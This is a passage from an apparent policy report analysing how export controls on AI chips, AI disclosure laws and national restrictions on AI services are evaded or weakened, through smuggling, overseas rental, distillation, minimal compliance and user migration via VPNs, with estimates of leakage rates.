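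The second case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Epoch AI counted the missing chips as up to 111,000 H100-equivalents, but allowed that none may have gone to China. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but Grunewald notes that two of those operators said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

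If Nvidia's later count is right, the documented total falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Other reporting suggests the total could be higher. According to The Information, two people who know a Megaspeed executive said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Both sources are unnamed, and some of those chips may already be on Epoch AI's list.

Confirmed smuggling is far smaller. Epoch AI notes a plea deal in only one of its twelve cases, which involved 1,776 chips, less than 1% of the total. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used public records to trace only 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities over six months, and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. These figures are minimums because C4ADS counted only chips named in documents.

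Section 3's condition for a profitable breach helps explain why the trade persists. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $1 million of servers can earn a smuggler $500,000 to $1 million before expenses. If the chance of punishment were 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to $4 million to deter the sale. The real chance of punishment is probably lower than the detection rate, because investigators can discover a shipment without being able to punish anyone for it, and reselling the chips within China is legal.

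The US government has begun to spend more on enforcement. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. Congress has since approved another $44 million for BIS, and the Trump administration has asked to double BIS's workforce. Gerut reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026. More than four-fifths came from two cases about manufacturing equipment and design technology, so the total is weak evidence of the risk to someone who smuggles finished AI chips.

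### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use an Nvidia chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. This was generally lawful as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, bought servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A controlled chip in Malaysia could therefore do the same work for a Chinese developer as one in Shanghai, though with some delay and some risk of losing access.

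Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production, besides the 660,000 from smugglers. For smuggled and rented chips to make up 45–49% of the total, Chinese companies would have to rent between about 300,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad. This rough calculation combines estimates made at different times, but it suggests that rental could be nearly as important as smuggling.

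Smuggling and renting are not always easy to tell apart from outside. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, so Alibaba looks like more than an ordinary customer. Chinese companies may also rent smuggled chips at home. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, the developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

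American officials tightened the rules in two steps. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too, a requirement dating from November 2023. That guidance concerned who may receive a chip, while the November 2026 rule also covers whom a foreign-owned data centre may serve. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

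The new rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for many commercial uses but well below the 2,048 slightly restricted chips that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The rule counts data centres that share resources through a network together, to prevent operators from dividing a large cluster among several buildings.

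Companies are already considering how to respond. The American law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count those sites together and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might separate the two simply to keep track of its obligations, but several separate facilities just below the threshold could also supply a Chinese customer with a good deal of computing power. They would be more useful for running finished models than for a single large training run, which needs fast connections between its chips.

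Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports. BIS also says that some earlier rental arrangements broke existing rules, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable. The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Three of these countries feature in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so the rule is aimed at both rental and smuggling.

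### Chips made in China

Of these alternatives, only Chinese-made chips could eventually make American controls irrelevant, but in 2025 they were still a poor substitute for many developers. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that were developed exclusively in China and whose hardware was known, and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. It attributed the preference for American chips to better performance, greater supply and more mature software. Changing suppliers means rewriting and retesting software, so a Chinese chip that is as fast at arithmetic as an Nvidia chip can still be worth less to a developer.

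Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that it could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Its main model at the time, the 910C, performs about four-fifths as much arithmetic as an H100, so 200,000 of them would match about 160,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers supplied three times as much computing power that year. However, Kessler was an official defending the controls, and his forecast may have been too low.

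Epoch AI's totals imply that Chinese manufacturers had supplied at most roughly 980,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. China had lawfully obtained or produced 1.2 million by then, of which about 220,000 came from H20s. The manufacturers' actual total must be lower than 980,000 because the remainder also includes older Nvidia chips such as the A800 and H800.

Two shortages limit China's production of AI chips. Advanced AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Chinese factories also lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which the Dutch company ASML makes but is not allowed to sell to China. SMIC, which manufactures processors for Huawei, has to use older machines, which raises costs and produces more defective chips.

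Huawei also obtained processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose role American officials have investigated. This is now harder because manufacturers must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip if its designer isn't on an approved list, and the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to rebut this presumption.

Beijing has helped Chinese chipmakers by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. It restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, after Washington had allowed sales again, and of the H200 in 2026. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. James judged that domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market. That judgment is compatible with Grunewald's estimate because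 it describes lawful sales inside China, where Beijing can exclude foreign competitors, and those sales don't include smuggled or rented chips.

Strong sales of Chinese chips also don't show that they match Nvidia's. A company may buy Huawei's chips because officials refused its application to import H200s. It may use them to answer customers' questions and still rent Nvidia chips abroad to train its next model.

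### Distillation of American models

Distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from chips it neither owns nor rents. An American company has done the expensive training and runs its model on its own chips, so the export controls don't restrict any of that computing. The Chinese developer needs only enough chips to train and run its own model.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competing models, so a Chinese developer that does so may breach a contract without breaking the chip controls.

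*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Crediting distillation lets American officials argue that the chip controls are working and that AI companies should guard their models better. Chinese developers would rather have credit for their own research.

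If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, further chip restrictions will do little to widen the gap while Chinese developers can still query the best American models. If better algorithms matter more, blocking those queries will also do little. A useful test would compare Chinese models from before and after an American company cut off suspicious accounts. If distillation is the main cause, later models from the developers that lost access should fall behind those from Chinese developers that never relied on distillation.

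### How much would have happened without the controls

The controls created the smuggling, since no one needs to smuggle a chip that is legal to buy. But without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought the same chips openly, and probably many more at lower prices, so most of the smuggled chips don't add to the computing power China would have had anyway. For the other three responses, at least part of the change would have happened without the controls.

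Chinese companies would have reasons to rent computing abroad even without export controls, because they have foreign customers and renting lets them expand without building a data centre. The controls probably explain most of the rental of Nvidia's best chips, which they could not lawfully import, but not all of Alibaba's or ByteDance's computing in Southeast Asia.

China's interest in making its own chips is older than the AI chip controls. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the United States restricted AI chips generally. But the United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist that year, so the company was already under American pressure. The later controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

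The reopening of H200 sales in 2026 partly tests whether American restrictions alone kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips. If they did, imports should have surged once sales reopened, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Beijing's restrictions therefore now hold back imports that Washington permits. Beijing might have acted differently if the United States had never imposed controls. Years of restrictions gave it reason to fear that Washington would cut off supplies again, and because a later change in American policy could not remove that fear, Beijing's response to the controls can continue after they are lifted.

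Distillation is the hardest response to attribute to export controls, because it saves money with or without them. A chip shortage makes the saving more valuable, so the controls probably increased the use of distillation in China, but no published estimate shows by how much.

### What happened when Washington restricted the H20

The best evidence that Chinese buyers switch between these routes comes from the months after April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of banned chips into China between April and July. The United States then let H20 sales resume, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. Soon afterwards China restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling rebounded.

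Economists measure this kind of shift with a *leakage rate*, the rise in unregulated activity that a rule causes, divided by the fall in regulated activity. China had bought H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s before the restriction. If those sales were spread over five quarters, the restriction stopped about 44,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Epoch AI's conversion of the Financial Times smuggling figure is also about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If all of that smuggling were new, the leakage rate would be about 100%, and the restriction would have left China's total computing supply unchanged.

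But much of the smuggling had begun before the restriction. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers moved about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024. The Financial Times counted only what its reporters could trace, so comparing its figure with Epoch AI's doesn't show how much smuggling increased.

Epoch AI's estimates rise to an average of 120,000 H100-equivalents per quarter in 2025, but much of this increase came from smugglers starting to sell Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. The number of smuggled chips grew by only about 25%, from 56,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to an average of 70,000 per quarter in 2025. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after product during the H20 restriction. The United States had never allowed its sale to China, and some buyers would have wanted it whether or not they could get H20s. Epoch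 AI's model also assumes that dealers could sell more during the restriction, so its estimates are not independent evidence of a surge.

The fall in demand after July is better evidence that buyers had switched. Blackwell chips were still attractive and still banned, so their arrival can't explain why demand weakened just as H20s seemed about to return. Most likely, the restriction pushed some buyers towards smugglers and the new chips brought in others. The leakage rate was probably above zero and below 100%, but it can't be estimated more precisely from the available figures.

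The H20 was also better suited to running models than to training them, while the B200 is good at both. A company that replaced its H20s with B200s totalling the same number of H100-equivalents would have gained chips better suited to training, the use that the controls were meant to limit most.

The November 2026 rule may cause a similar shift. A Chinese developer that loses rented chips in Malaysia could buy smuggled ones, use more Huawei chips, distil more from American models, or rent smaller amounts from several operators. Unlike in April 2025, the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia should also make smuggling harder. Prices would give an early sign of how companies had responded. If the price of smuggled chips in China rises after the February deadline, renters are probably competing for a limited supply. If it stays flat while rental falls, they have probably found another source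 of computing power or are managing with less.

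## Minimal compliance with disclosure rules

A disclosure rule only requires a company to publish information, and relies on customers, courts or officials to act on it. A company that wants to carry on as before can publish a document that satisfies the rule's wording but gives those readers nothing they can use.

### Why companies publish so little

A company subject to a disclosure rule usually writes the disclosure itself. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level".

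Detailed disclosure can also be expensive. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a full description of training data makes copyright and privacy lawsuits more likely. They expect California to enforce AB 2013 through its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors. If a detailed summary raised the chance of a loss that size by one in 10,000, it would cost a developer $150,000 on average, equal to 60 maximum penalties. A list of data suppliers would also reveal to rivals which data to buy.

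Officials can quickly see whether a document exists, but checking its contents takes expertise and access to the data. American food regulators have struggled with this for decades. Shen and colleagues report that 48% of products randomly sampled in 1994 had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the agencies later stopped random checks. If officials check only that a document exists, a company's best strategy is to disclose as little as they will accept.

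### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants that the tool is in use.

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

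In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, if their recruiters weigh the score differently. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty *null compliance*.

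The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. If half of the 267 used covered tools, about 10% of those required to post an audit had done so. If only a tenth used them, the compliance rate was about 50%.

Some evidence suggests that employers withheld unfavourable audits. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, but Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't prove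 that employers withheld audits for this reason.

At least one employer did change its conduct because of the law. It told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

Published audits can also leave out data that could change their results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Many lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and counting those applicants could often have brought the tools' ratios below 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above left their sex blank, and that all were women and 10 of them advanced. The true rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. The law also lets employers leave some historical data out of an audit if they disclose the choice, according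 to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These companies were the easiest to check because they had published their audits.

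The agency relied mainly on complaints and received few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them, so an employer that posts nothing still runs little risk.

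### Training-data summaries in California and Europe

California's legislature wanted AB 2013 to let consumers compare AI systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The law requires developers to disclose the sources of their training data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, among other things. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted documents of varying detail by 1 January 2026. xAI sued to overturn the law.

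The first disclosures did little to help consumers compare systems. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes those from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general, closely following the statute's "high-level summary" wording. Even precise disclosures might not help consumers choose, because most developers train on as much of the public internet as they can.

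The European Union's AI Act gives developers less freedom over format. Since August 2025 they have had to publish a training-data summary for each new general-purpose model, using a six-page official template. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that free open-source models are not exempt. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. The European Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so the companies risked little by waiting.

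The researchers did find four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored each on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and its wording clear. Their transparency scores for three of the five documents differ most on the origins of the data:

| Part of the template | Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
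|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 100% | 96% | 4% |
| Data scraped from websites | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Data from users | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 60% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 92% | 52% |
| Whole document | 93% | 83% | 33% |

The Apertus summary fills in every field and marks those that don't apply. Hugging Face lost points on synthetic data partly because it left out the field for models available on the market and listed those models in the next field. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft stated that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft's document has no section on data from users.

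Microsoft may not have meant its Phi-4 document as the summary the AI Act requires. The document is titled "Data Summary" and doesn't mention the Act. Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027. The document shows how a company can fill in a field without answering the question, but it isn't evidence of a breach.

The developers that published good summaries also had less to fear from disclosing details. Bria AI, whose summary scored 87%, says it trained only on licensed data, so it had few sources to explain and little reason to expect a copyright suit. The scores measure how well a document answers the template's questions, so a false "no" could earn full marks. A new search for summaries from the large developers would show whether the threat of fines since August 2026 has changed what they publish.

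*MÖVE* (2026), a June assessment of models for the German public sector, found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice documented their models only slightly better than those that hadn't. The signatories did better mostly in their guidance on using the models, while training data remained poorly documented almost everywhere.

Copyright owners would need far more than either law requires. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. Developers would find it much harder to meet that requirement with vague answers, but it would also increase the risk of lawsuits that already makes them vague.

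### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Besides the safety framework, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had released fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

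Not all of this is due to SB 53. Twelve companies had published frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, before California passed the law (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the state AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation relied on OpenAI's specific promise, and would have been much harder to make if OpenAI had promised only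 to "consider" such risks. Regulators should therefore compare each new framework with the previous one to see whether firm commitments have become vague.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", because a framework describes plans and doesn't show that anyone carried them out. Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful because the law also empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. This should help with verification, since an inspector can compare the two versions.

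### Whether AI companies have become more open

A yearly index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether they name their largest data sources. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But new entrants can't explain the whole fall, because several returning companies also lost points: Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies withdrew information they used to provide. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

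The 2025 index appeared in December, before AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect, so it can't measure their effects, but it can serve as a baseline for judging them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which is a sign of minimal effort. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

### When disclosure changes conduct

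A disclosure rule works only if someone reads the information and acts on it, and the company responds by improving what it does. Shen and colleagues warn that companies may respond in other ways. When the United States required food labels to declare sesame, an allergen, some producers added sesame to their products and declared it, because this was safer for them than trying to keep traces out.

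Later research has cast doubt on the best-known success story, which comes from Los Angeles County. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. In 2019 the legal scholar Daniel Ho, who also worked on Shen's paper, and two colleagues re-examined the result with better data. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, which made the later years look healthier. When they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading, they got a similar fall.

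Drinking water rules provide better evidence. In the late 1990s the US government began requiring water utilities to report contaminants to their customers every year, and larger utilities had to mail the report. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that the mailing requirement cut violations of health and other standards at larger Massachusetts utilities by 30–44%. Most customers can't switch to another water supplier, so the pressure presumably came from complaints and embarrassment.

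But utilities also gamed the figures. A larger utility broke the rule on bacteria if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. If 3 of its 40 samples were positive, it could take 20 more and, if those were clean, bring the rate down from 7.5% to exactly 5%. In 2009 Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found that Massachusetts utilities took extra samples in this way and would otherwise have had many more violations.

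Even so, the water reports gave customers a measured quantity next to a legal limit, which AI summaries usually lack. A customer who reads that a utility exceeded the limit for lead knows what to complain about, but wouldn't know from reading that a model learned from "publicly available online content."

### Questions for drafting a disclosure duty

Before adopting a disclosure rule, its drafters can write the emptiest answer that would probably satisfy each required field. If the answer would be useless to the intended reader, the field needs different wording. These examples are invented, apart from the first empty answer, which Shen and colleagues give as typical:

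| Required field | Emptiest answer | Wording that is harder to satisfy emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | "Publicly available online content" | The five largest sources by volume, and the share from each |
| Amount of data | "More than a trillion words" | A range whose top is at most twice its bottom |
| Copyrighted works | "The data may include protected works" | Yes or no, with the main types of work |
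| Use of a hiring tool | No notice at all | A statement from every employer of whether it uses one and, if so, why the law does or doesn't apply |
| Limits on dangerous models | "We release models only if the risks are acceptable" | The test result that would stop a release, and who decides |

Requiring every employer to state whether it uses hiring software would largely solve the problem of null compliance, because an employer that said nothing would be breaking the rule. The requirement would also burden thousands of employers that use no such software, so the statement should be very short.

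Drafters should also ask how an honest answer could hurt the company. If it would invite lawsuits, they can have the company send the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only a summary, though the public then has to trust the regulator. They could instead protect companies from lawsuits based on what they disclose, but this would take evidence away from the people harmed.

A company's disclosure is more reliable if someone can check it against a record the company doesn't control. Shen and colleagues discuss a search tool that would tell writers whether a developer had trained on their work. A regulator would have to specify how the tool checks for this. If it searched only for exact matches, a developer could train on slightly altered copies and truthfully report no matches.

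Gerchick and colleagues found that New York employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. A public archive run by the city would preserve those results and spare applicants from searching for audits themselves, a task at which most of Wright's students failed.

Finally, drafters should be able to name who would read the document and which decision it would change. If they can't, a direct requirement may work better than a more detailed form. For example, New York could have set a minimum impact ratio for hiring tools instead of relying on applicants to find the audits and avoid employers with bad results.

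## Movement of AI use to unregulated providers and countries

A rule on chatbots or image generators affects only the providers that obey it. Their users can move to a provider that ignores the rule or operates where it doesn't apply, much as some buyers of H20 chips turned to smugglers in 2025. The leakage rate used for those chips can also measure how much AI use moves this way.

### When leakage makes a rule harmful

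Suppose that people use regulated AI services 100 times a day and unregulated ones 10 times. After a rule takes effect, regulated use falls to 60 and unregulated use rises to 34. These figures are invented, and they assume that nothing would have changed without the rule. The leakage rate is

(34 − 10) / (100 − 60) = 24/40 = 60%.

Total use has fallen from 110 to 94, but if each unregulated use does twice as much harm as a regulated one, total harm has risen from 120 (100 + 2 × 10) to 128 (60 + 2 × 34). Harm would have stayed at 120 if the leakage rate had been 50%. In general, if an unregulated use does h times as much harm, the break-even leakage rate is 1/h, so at five times the harm it is 20%.

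This calculation assumes that the remaining regulated uses are no safer than before, which is realistic for a ban but not for a rule that improves the service. If the 60 remaining uses each became 20% less harmful, total harm would be 116, and the break-even leakage rate would rise from 50% to 65%. A safety rule can therefore reduce total harm at a higher leakage rate than a ban that drives away the same number of users.

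### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of leakage from an online service come from pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 American states have required these sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of these states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, have a Czech owner and ignored the laws. The visitors Pornhub blocked could stop watching pornography, change sites, or use a *virtual private network* (VPN), a service that makes a device appear to be somewhere else.

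In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google searches to study how people responded to state age-verification laws. They used states without such laws to estimate what people in the affected states would otherwise have searched for. Over three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% below this estimate, searches for XVideos were 48% above it, and searches for VPNs were 24% above it. The results held up across 3,200 estimates that used different methods and comparison groups.

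Dividing 48 by 51 gives 94%, which is not a valid leakage rate because Google publishes only relative search volumes, so each percentage has a different base. Google may also place a VPN user's searches in the wrong state.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems. They used browsing records from about 550,000 people who had installed tracking software from the research company Comscore, which records visits even when someone uses a VPN. They compared states where Pornhub had shut down with states where it hadn't, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to 8 weeks after. Before the shutdowns, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most used adult sites. This is what happened to that time:

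| Response | Minutes a week |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 |
| Continued on sites that restricted access, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 |
| Stopped | 0.49 |

The leakage rate depends on how the analyst classifies VPN visits. If a VPN visit to Pornhub counts as regulated use, regulated use fell by 0.98 minutes and unregulated use rose by 0.49, a rate of 50%. If it counts as unregulated, because nobody checked the visitor's age, regulated use fell by 2.39 minutes and unregulated use rose by 1.90, a rate of 80%. The 80% figure is more useful to a legislator who wants age checks, and the 50% figure to one who fears that users will move to worse sites.

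Neither rate includes the 2.29 minutes that people were already spending on sites that ignored the laws. That time isn't leakage, because it hadn't moved from other sites, but it limited the laws' effect more than switching between sites did. Total time on these 25 sites fell by only about 10%.

The browsing records also show that search data can overstate growth in the use of a site. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches. But time on XVideos and XNXX together rose by at most 28%, much less than the 48% rise in searches for XVideos. Newcomers to a site probably search for its name more often than regular visitors do.

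Brown and colleagues could not observe private browsing, and their panel contained no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. Their indirect evidence on minors is contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but households with children cut back more than other households.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An early test involving AI itself came in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy. Access returned on 28 April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the work of more than 36,000 software developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the code-sharing site GitHub during the four working days before the ban and the four after it.

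The ban had no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, though they resolved about a third fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers produced more. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to record any output, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) had originally reported, based on about 8,000 users, that the ban halved the chance of Italian developers releasing software during those two days. The later paper replaces that result.

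Both versions found that Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 10%. The VPN searches declined within days, possibly because people had found a VPN that worked.

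None of this gives a leakage rate, because nobody counted how many people stopped using ChatGPT or kept using it through a VPN. The absence of an overall effect on output has several possible explanations. Developers may have evaded the ban, ChatGPT may not yet have made much difference to their work, or they may have relied on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't affect. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, explains that Italians who kept using ChatGPT make the effect of losing it look smaller than it was. It used only data from the ban's first week to limit this problem.

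Longer restrictions have also failed to prevent use. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's style, such as its frequent use of the word "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of scientific papers. By August 2023, ChatGPT had helped to write about 12.6% of them, and use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access. Most of the papers from those countries came from China, where no major domestic alternative was yet open to the public.

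Higher use in restricted countries doesn't mean the restrictions increased it. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help, so use might have been even higher with legal access. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and again found more use in the restricted ones. Scientists can also find workarounds more easily than most people, so the result may not apply to the general public.

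### What applies to other AI services

AI companies also tend to enforce national restrictions by checking a user's apparent location, which a VPN can change. As with adult websites, a well-known company has more to lose than a small foreign one by ignoring a law.

But one adult site is a close substitute for another, whereas an AI service may be much better than its rivals or hold months of a user's conversations. Companies can also ask for a phone number or a bank card, which are harder to disguise than a location. These differences should reduce leakage from the best AI services. Open-weight models could increase it, because no provider can cut off a user who has downloaded one.

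### Teenagers and companion chatbots

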